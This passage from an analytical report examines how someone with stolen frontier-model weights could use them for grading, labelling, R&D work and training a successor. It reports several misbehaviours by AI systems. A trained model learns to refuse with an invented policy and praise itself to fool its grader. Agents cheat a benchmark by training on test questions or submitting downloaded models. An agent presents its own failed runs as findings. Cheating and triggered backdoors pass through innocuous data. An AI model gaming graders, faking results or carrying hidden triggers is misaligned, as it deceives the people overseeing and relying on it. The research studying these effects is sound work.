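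A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics even when the answer is right. A process reward model scores every step separately. These scores show the model in training where it went wrong, but someone has to label all those steps. *DC-W2S* (2026) describes an attempt to train such a grader for biology from unreliable labels by selecting the most trustworthy ones.

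Older reward models output a number straight away, while many newer graders write an analysis first. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used different graders to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 hard maths problems without reference answers. The scores below are averages over five maths competitions.

| Grader | Score after training |
|---|---|
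| None (the original model) | 35.2 |
| Best of three conventional reward models, 7 billion parameters | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B itself, reasoning first | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning first | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B after special training as a grader | 43.4 |

The largest grader was not the best. The special training used answers generated by Qwen3-1.7B, so they were the same kind of answers the grader would later mark. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the grader on other models' answers instead, it did slightly worse than with no special training. A thief who holds the weights can retrain the stolen model this way for each successor, which a customer who only gets text back cannot do.

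DeepSeek built a grader for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check against a reference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a model to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The grader could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults, so DeepSeek trained a second grader to check whether the faults were real. The average quality of the first grader's analyses, as scored by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

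The improved grader then served as the reward model for training a proof-writing model. About three quarters of the reward depended on the proof and the rest on how honestly the model assessed its own work. Given a lot of computing power per problem, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

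### Labelling at scale

A grader can also label existing data. Running a frontier model over trillions of tokens of web text would cost far too much, so developers have a large model rate a sample and then train a much smaller one to imitate the ratings. Hugging Face did this to build FineWeb-Edu, a dataset it released in 2024. It had Llama 3 70B rate nearly half a million web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. The classifier scored the rest of a 15-trillion-token collection, and the team kept about 1.3 trillion tokens. A stolen model would probably improve this kind of filtering very little, since open-weight models can already distinguish educational text from advertising.

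The same approach can produce graders that take little compute to run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, score about 164,000 answers, and trained smaller models on the scores. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter grader's agreement with the large model from 42 to 88, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

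That was not enough to make it a good reward model. Models trained with such graders got steadily higher marks from them, but eventually got steadily lower marks from GPT-OSS-120B. Small graders did much better if they had also learned from the large model's written reasoning. Graders that learned to reason without those examples failed like the others, even though one of them agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost as often. This is another use for the full reasoning that a thief with the weights can record.

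DeepSeek then automated the labelling of proofs. Its grader wrote several independent analyses of each new proof, and further runs checked whether the faults it reported were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof got full marks. DeepSeek threw out the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling. A thief could save a good deal of expert time in the same way, although DeepSeek needed mathematicians to get started.

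### Is judging easier than producing?

The thief wants a successor better than the stolen model, so the stolen model would eventually have to grade work it could not have produced. This might still work if judging is easier than producing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says a large literature has repeatedly found that it is, but cites an exception in which models were better at writing software tests than at telling which tests were correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several reasons why judging can be easier. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and for many computational problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. Models can also prefer a stronger model's answers to their own without being able to match them.

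Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models could pick the right answer from a list much more easily than they could produce it. But on the same benchmarks, judging a single answer with nothing to compare it to was almost as hard as producing one. Shao and colleagues say that models trained only on final answers often declare flawed proofs valid. DeepSeek had to use training to make judging proofs easier for its models than writing them.

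A model can improve to some extent by grading itself. In the table above, Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.6 points this way, but training it specially to grade its own answers brought no further improvement. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model that learned from its own feedback solved 39.4% of problems after twenty rounds of checking and revision, while one that learned from a specially trained verifier solved 43.3% after the same number of rounds.

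Some of these gains may not come from the grader's judgement. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a grader with random weights still produced a model that beat its original version in 55.8% of comparisons. The best trained grader raised this to 70%, and more capable graders generally did better.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) studied labellers that are weaker than the models they train. They trained a strong pretrained model on a weaker model's answers and measured how much of the performance gap between the two it closed. Suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong one would score 80 if trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 70 after training on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, it has recovered half the gap. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism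 for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor.

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform that supervisor because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining, and even poor labels can indicate which of its abilities to use. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during pretraining and found that this effect appears only after enough pretraining. Its theory also predicts that the student improves at first, then plateaus at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that too much training makes the student copy the supervisor's errors.

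A thief could probably use a stolen model to supervise a somewhat stronger successor, since the gap in ability would be much smaller than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. But much of the successor's extra ability would have to come from its pretraining, which the thief would need chips to run. The stolen model's labels would mainly help to bring out that ability.

The supervisor may also label more accurately with help from a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge whether stronger models' answers were correct. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, while the model it judged could solve 62.5%. In three of five pairings, the labels were better when an independent critic took part than when the model that wrote the answer argued for it unopposed. Most of the benefit came from a single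 critique. The critic made no real difference in the other two pairings, where it was about as bad as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these labels. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment that did train models with a weaker grader. Their accuracy in mathematics rose, but they also learned to exploit the grader.

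### How errors add up

An unreliable grader, like an unreliable automatic check, does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose 5% of the answers are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 45 of the 140 accepted answers, or 32%, are correct.

Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning in the model being trained, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward.

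The thief could grade every answer twice and keep those that pass both times. If the errors were independent, about 40 correct answers and 10 wrong ones would remain, so 81% would be correct. But two runs of the same model often make the same mistake. Even different graders have similar weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 53,000 errors made by a weak and a strong grader. Both made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions: they gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for things the answer only implied, and for being on roughly the right topic.

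Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how often graders wrongly credit a criterion, using the majority view of three frontier models as the standard. GPT-4o-mini did so in 10.3% of its medical judgements and 19.8% of its scientific ones, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and 4.4% and 4.1% for GPT-5. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was almost as accurate as the closed GPT-5, so a stolen model would add little to grading of this kind. However, the graded answers came from a small model, and a frontier successor's mistakes would be harder to spot.

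Much the same seems true of writing rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, the resulting HealthBench scores ranged only from 31.1% to 34.2%. Giving one of those models, o3-mini, the reference answers raised its result from 32.4% to 35.9%. A stolen model might therefore be more useful for answering hard questions than for turning the answers into rubrics.

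### Over-optimisation

A grader's errors get worse over a long training run because the model being trained learns to cause them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias does not, so training rewards the features the grader favours, such as length or claims to be correct, along with quality.

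Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using one reward model in place of people's real preferences and training others to imitate it. They then trained models to score well with the imitators. As a model moved further from its starting point, its score from the original reward model rose at first and then stalled or fell, even though its score from the imitator kept rising.

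Adding more labels improves the trained model, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the gain cannot exceed roughly σ√(2 × min{K, log(pM)}), where K is how far training moves the model, M is the number of labelled comparisons, p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ is how much answers vary in quality. If p is 1 and the number of labels is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 22%. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the same pattern. The bound assumes that the labels do not depend on what the model later learns to write, so grading its new answers during training could do better.

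In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained very small models on school maths problems with a range of graders, none of which saw the correct answers. The table shows three of the results for a model with half a billion parameters, before and after 150 training steps.

| Grader | Answers accepted | Answers actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
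| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Even rewards based on the correct answers did not clearly improve the model in the last row, so its flat result is not necessarily due to the grader. The drops in the other two rows are harder to attribute to anything else. Within a family of graders, the larger ones held up better.

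Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same thing with a larger model and better graders. They looked at the medical criteria that, according to its grader, a model had newly learned to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other model kept improving.

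A stronger grader cannot make up for a bad rubric. Even after a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, frontier models preferred its answers when they had the rubric but preferred the original model's answers when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. In a cruder example from *OPD Before RL*, the average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 once the grader stopped giving answers credit for merely claiming to be correct.

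Liu and colleagues' reasoning graders only appeared to avoid the problem. GPT-OSS-120B also gave high marks to the models trained with them, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented policy that forbade it, and add a note praising its own refusal. This still worked on GPT-OSS-120B after the researchers rewrote the grading instructions to catch the trick. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated this model's creative writing above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

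If a thief uses the stolen model both to grade a successor during training and to test it afterwards, the successor could learn to fool the model and then pass its tests for the same reason. To catch this, someone would have to read the successor's answers or test it on tasks that a program can check.

Graders also tend to favour their own writing, a known bias that Elasky and colleagues list along with favouring longer answers and being swayed by the order of two answers. Developers can correct for order by grading each pair both ways round. A stolen model's preference for its own style is harder to deal with, because a successor trained on its output will probably write like it, and the grader might reward the resemblance and reinforce shared mistakes. Mixing in graders from other model families, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for their evaluation, should reduce this.

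### What grading costs

Suppose the thief trains on 100,000 prompts with 16 answers each, and grading each answer takes 5,000 tokens, including the question, the answer and the grader's reasoning. That is 100,000 × 16 × 5,000, or 8 billion tokens. At 1.1 million tokens per chip-hour, the rate given earlier for a model with 70 billion parameters, this takes about 7,300 chip-hours, or just over seven hours on 1,000 chips. A frontier model may well be slower, but much of the 5,000 tokens would be text it reads, which takes less chip time than text it writes.

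More careful methods cost more. The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the number of gradings.

| Method | Gradings per prompt | Total tokens | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer once | 16 | 8 billion | 7 hours |
| Compare each answer with one chosen at random, in both orders | 30 | 15 billion | 14 hours |
| Check 7.5 rubric criteria separately | 120 | 60 billion | 2 days |
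| Compare every pair, in both orders | 240 | 120 billion | 5 days |
| Analyse each answer 64 times | 1,024 | 512 billion | 19 days |

DeepSeek used 64 analyses per proof when its finished model attempted competition problems, which is probably too many for routine training. Even the least demanding method needs far more gradings than DeepSeek could have got from Claude in the campaign Anthropic describes. If all 150,000 requests had been for grading, they would have covered 16 answers to each of fewer than 10,000 prompts.

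Grading can use a large share of the chips. Liu and colleagues used 32 chips to train their models and another 32 to run the reasoning graders, which had at most 8 billion parameters. A thief short of chips could have the stolen model label a sample and train a smaller grader to do the rest, but in these experiments smaller graders were generally easier to exploit.

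## How much research and engineering work can a stolen model do?

To build a successor, a thief needs training data and a grader, but someone also has to clean the data, write the training code, keep thousands of chips running, and decide which of many possible improvements to try. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI's first attempt at a full list of this work, has more than sixty tasks. Its scale for rating them runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

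Current models do some research and engineering work almost unaided but are still poor at other parts of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most detailed figures from inside a laboratory, based on the company's own use of Claude.

### Data and training code

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training from start to finish. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, one benchmark to improve it on, one chip, internet access and ten hours, but no training data or starter code.

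In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It looked for public training data, wrote the training code, and added a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and would have taken nearly 15 hours, so it timed out, leaving Claude about four hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained a model, and tracked down a missing file that stopped the model from loading. It then retrained on 30,000 examples. The score rose from 0% to 37.3%, for $4.62 in model fees. A competent engineer would probably have estimated the length of the first training run before starting it, but Claude recovered without help.

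As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026.

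Epoch AI found similar evidence in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same optimisation test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. A frontier laboratory's training code has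 had years of tuning, so it has much less waste to remove. The comparison with a skilled person also doesn't show how much faster a person could make the code with more time.

### Chip-level code

Training speed also depends on low-level code that controls how the chips carry out each calculation. Engineers write much of this code for Nvidia's chips in a system called CUDA, which is unusually difficult for models.

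*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long tasks in AI research and engineering, with three attempts at each task and 2 to 12 hours per attempt. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a deliberately poor starting version and an expert's solution. On the four CUDA tasks, the agents were slower to find good solutions than on any other kind of task, and more of their changes failed to run or gave wrong results.

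The choice of model also mattered most on the CUDA tasks, where the average scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.40, compared with 0.15 on a set of puzzles. So chip-level code may be one of the jobs for which a thief would most want a stronger model, although four tasks is a small sample.

### Failed runs

A training run on thousands of chips can fail for many reasons, and the chips do nothing useful while engineers look for the cause. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days of work.

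That is one success, chosen by the company. More broadly, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded.

It's harder to say how well models can oversee a very large training run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that this work involves rules of thumb and quick interventions, and that data on how much AI helps are limited. A program can check whether a job still crashes, but interpreting an unusual fluctuation in the training curve may require experience with similar ones.

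### Designing and running experiments

The most striking result in Anthropic's report comes from an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how best to train a strong model with a weaker supervisor. The measure was again the share of the performance gap between the two that the training closed.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

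The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about what two people work in ten weeks, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, so the agents could try one idea after another and see at once which ones raised the score. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method can do well on a small test because it exploits something peculiar to that test, and a thief would care only about methods that still work on a full-sized successor. Even so, agents that can run this many experiments with so little supervision would be very useful to a laboratory that has good tests.

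PostTrainBench is a more independent measure of the same kind of ability. The scores below are weighted averages across four small models and seven benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. They come from Rank and colleagues and from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a system for organising agents that train models. A scaffold is the software that lets a model run commands, receive the results and keep track of its work.

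| Agent's model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained models) | None | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Claude Code | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| None (the makers' own post-trained versions) | None | 51.1 |

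The best score in March 2026 was 23.2, so agents improved quickly over the year. The November results do not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well score higher.

The comparison with the makers' own versions is unfair to both sides. The makers used thousands of chip-hours, while each agent had ten. But the makers needed a model that was good at many tasks, and an agent could focus on one benchmark. Agents have beaten the makers on narrow goals. One raised Gemma-3-4B's score to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, where Google's version scored 67%. Agents were far behind the makers in competition mathematics and creative writing.

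Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Rank and colleagues used another model to detect this and gave those runs the untrained model's score.

Li and colleagues found a different weakness on model-development tasks. Almost every change the agents made ran properly, but the agents were worse at keeping improvements and recovering from bad changes than on any other kind of task.

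### Choosing directions

A laboratory can run only a few of the experiments its staff think of, so it matters which ones they choose. Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose what to do next, using 129 real moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked each to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

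Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. On these figures, a model that chose every step would choose better than the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's steps had similar room for improvement. A model might still be valuable as a second opinion, particularly if the researcher can recognise a good suggestion.

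Agents rarely come up with new methods. Li and colleagues examined each model's best solution to each of the 36 tasks and counted only three of the 252 solutions as genuinely novel. The rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that improved an image-recognition model by 27 percentage points. The largest gain came from adding a standard component, and the agent adapted its later ideas from published papers. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

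Anthropic responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems largely right, especially for a thief who is behind, because a follower can get a long way with published methods. But leading laboratories keep many of their best methods secret, so an agent can't look them up.

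### How much faster do people work?

None of this shows how much more a research team gets done with AI. In early 2025, METR ran the best-known controlled trial of AI's effect on software work. It randomly assigned tasks from 16 experienced open-source developers to be done with or without AI tools. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when allowed to use it. The confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer.

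The models have improved a great deal since then. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Timing also became difficult when people worked on something else while an agent was busy. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall and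 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This hints that the missing tasks would have raised the average, but nobody timed them, so the size of the increase is unknown.

People's own estimates are much higher. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

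One reason for the difference is that people use AI for work that would otherwise not be worth the effort. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Counting it as four years of saved labour would greatly exaggerate its value, because, according to Anthropic, the work would not have happened without AI.

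Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 8 times as fast. Total output then rises 1.8-fold if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and 4.5-fold if extra code can fairly easily replace other work, according to a formula that METR (2026) uses. METR doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth for AI research.

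Differences in models and methods help explain why Anthropic's staff report large gains while METR's trials found small ones. The trials mostly tested older models on tasks that people were willing to do without AI, while the staff poll collected impressions from enthusiastic users of a much stronger model. Someone who stole a current frontier model would probably gain more than METR's trials found, but less than the code counts suggest.

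### Can a model take over a whole piece of work?

Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models it tested in November met that standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

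According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models in the previous round, in October, were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both averaged 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the work over. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could act on. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher at a frontier laboratory who acted on such a result could waste a lot of computing power.

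The headline finding makes models look less capable than they are, though. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them, models will always fail most of those that remain. Hong and colleagues also point out that an imperfect result can still help someone who can check and correct it. Another limitation is that Epoch AI studies the AI industry, so its work includes a lot of writing and judgement and none of the large training runs that a thief would want help with.

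### What carries over to a thief

The laboratories' evidence comes from models working alongside the people who built them, on code and chips those people know well. Google gives much the same reason for expecting the weights alone to be worth less to a thief.

How much the scaffold matters varies by model. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold but only 7.7% with OpenCode, a general-purpose alternative. The lower score is barely above what the models scored before the agent trained them, so with OpenCode the agent hardly improved them. Gemini 3 Pro lost about three points with OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost nothing.

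Li and colleagues ran newer models with Claude Code and with scaffolds designed by the models' own makers. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code gave more consistent results with their makers' scaffolds, but their best results hardly changed. Newer models may depend less on a particular scaffold, though the comparison with older models also involves different tasks. Some of the software is also easy to get, since OpenAI publishes the code for Codex and a thief could download it. The internal tools that connect a model to a laboratory's clusters and records would be harder to get.

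Chips could be a bigger obstacle. A thief who can't buy enough Nvidia chips might use another maker's, which need different low-level code. Models already have difficulty writing CUDA code for Nvidia chips, and there is probably much less public code for the alternatives that they could have learned from.

Staff matter because someone has to catch the model's mistakes. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. Its engineers are very experienced at working with Claude, and in METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. A rival laboratory's researchers may be just as experienced, but if the laboratory wants to keep the theft secret, it might let only a few of them use the model.

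### Can the stolen model close the gap?

A stolen model that is good at engineering can help adapt the thief's laboratory to use it. It can connect itself to the thief's clusters, translate code from one kind of chip to another, and write tests and documentation. The thief can also train it further on the laboratory's code.

Models already work quite well in unfamiliar environments. PostTrainBench agents start with an empty project and a model someone else built. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, which often requires getting a stranger's software to run. According to Anthropic, success rates on CORE-Bench rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum in fifteen months.

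Better software can also make up for much of a model's weakness. TrainExplorer has its agents choose methods from a library of over 300 papers and change one part of the training process at a time, so that they can tell what helped. This raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7 to 39.0. The tools in *AutoTrainess* (2026) raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0 to 26.9, although smaller agent models did poorly with them. As far as the papers show, people designed both systems, so the results are evidence that a laboratory can close the gap, but not that a stolen model could do so alone. The results also show how far a thief could get with an open-weight model and good software.

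A thief could also give the stolen model records of its past experiments, but this does not always help. When Li and colleagues gave models the lessons from earlier tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017, because the lessons can include wrong conclusions.

Adapting would take time, but it would delay the successor by less than that, because work would continue at the old pace in the meantime. In the earlier example, a 1.5-fold speed-up cut twelve months of work to eight. If the speed-up began only after two months of setting up, the thief would finish in 2 + 10/1.5 months, or about 8.7, which is about three weeks later than without the delay.

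Within a few months, a large rival laboratory that already uses coding agents would probably be getting most of the engineering help that the model gives its developer. A group without its own clusters, tests and researchers would have far more to build and fewer people who could check the model's work. The stolen model can't supply missing chips, but it could make training code more efficient and so get somewhat more work out of the chips the thief has.

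## What faults, refusals and traces might a stolen model bring with it?

A thief who uses a stolen model also takes on its flaws. Wrong answers are the most obvious, and filtering the training data removes many of them, but other flaws are harder to catch. A model trained on the stolen model's text can pick up a trait that no reader could find in that text, and an agent that cheats on a task can look just like one that succeeded. The developer may also have trained the model not to work for a thief, and the model's outputs may leave traces in a successor that the developer could recognise.

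### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire its teacher's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
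2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. The researchers train a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher's animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

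One explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. Models use some of the same weights for numbers and animals, so training a student to reproduce those numbers also changes its answers about animals. A model with a different starting point stores things differently, so training it on the same numbers should not have this effect.

The evidence mostly fits this. Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls passed between models built on the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not pass between Qwen and OLMo, another open-weight model, in either direction. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo model, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. In at least one experiment, which Vo and colleagues attribute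 to Aden-Ali and colleagues, a trait did pass between different architectures when the data were ordinary language instead of numbers.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that traits more serious than a love of owls can pass on the same way. They made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking, then trained students on number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and ordinary testing can easily miss one.

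Abilities can also pass from a teacher model to its student. One student trained on a teacher's answers to questions unrelated to counting letters, and its letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher scored 95.2%.

Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait lasts by training ten generations of students. Each student started as a fresh copy of the same base model and learned from the previous generation's numbers. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth did so in 21.1%. The researchers had chosen two of the three teachers because the filter kept most of their data, so other teachers' traits might fade faster.

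Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared with low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of training that leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small add-on, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In the wolf experiment, removing them at test time cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed that the effect is real, but found that its strength varied with the trait and the task, and that one model, Ministral, didn't show it.

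A model may still have a trait that doesn't show in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements still showed that the students' internal activity had shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers.

### Training from scratch or building on the stolen weights

Current evidence suggests that subliminal learning poses little risk to a thief who pretrains a successor from scratch, because the successor and the stolen model would have different base models. Ordinary imitation is a bigger concern, because if the stolen model's answers are visibly overconfident or flattering, any model trained on enough of them will tend to answer the same way.

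A thief who builds on the stolen weights gets the model's traits along with them. Subliminal learning would matter mainly when the thief tried to remove a trait. Suppose the thief retrains the model to cheat less, then trains it further on data written by an unaltered copy. Some of the cheating might come back, even if a filter removed every example of it from the data. This is less likely if the thief trains all the weights, as a large laboratory probably would. But some of the most reliable demonstrations used OpenAI's own models through its training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models to future work.

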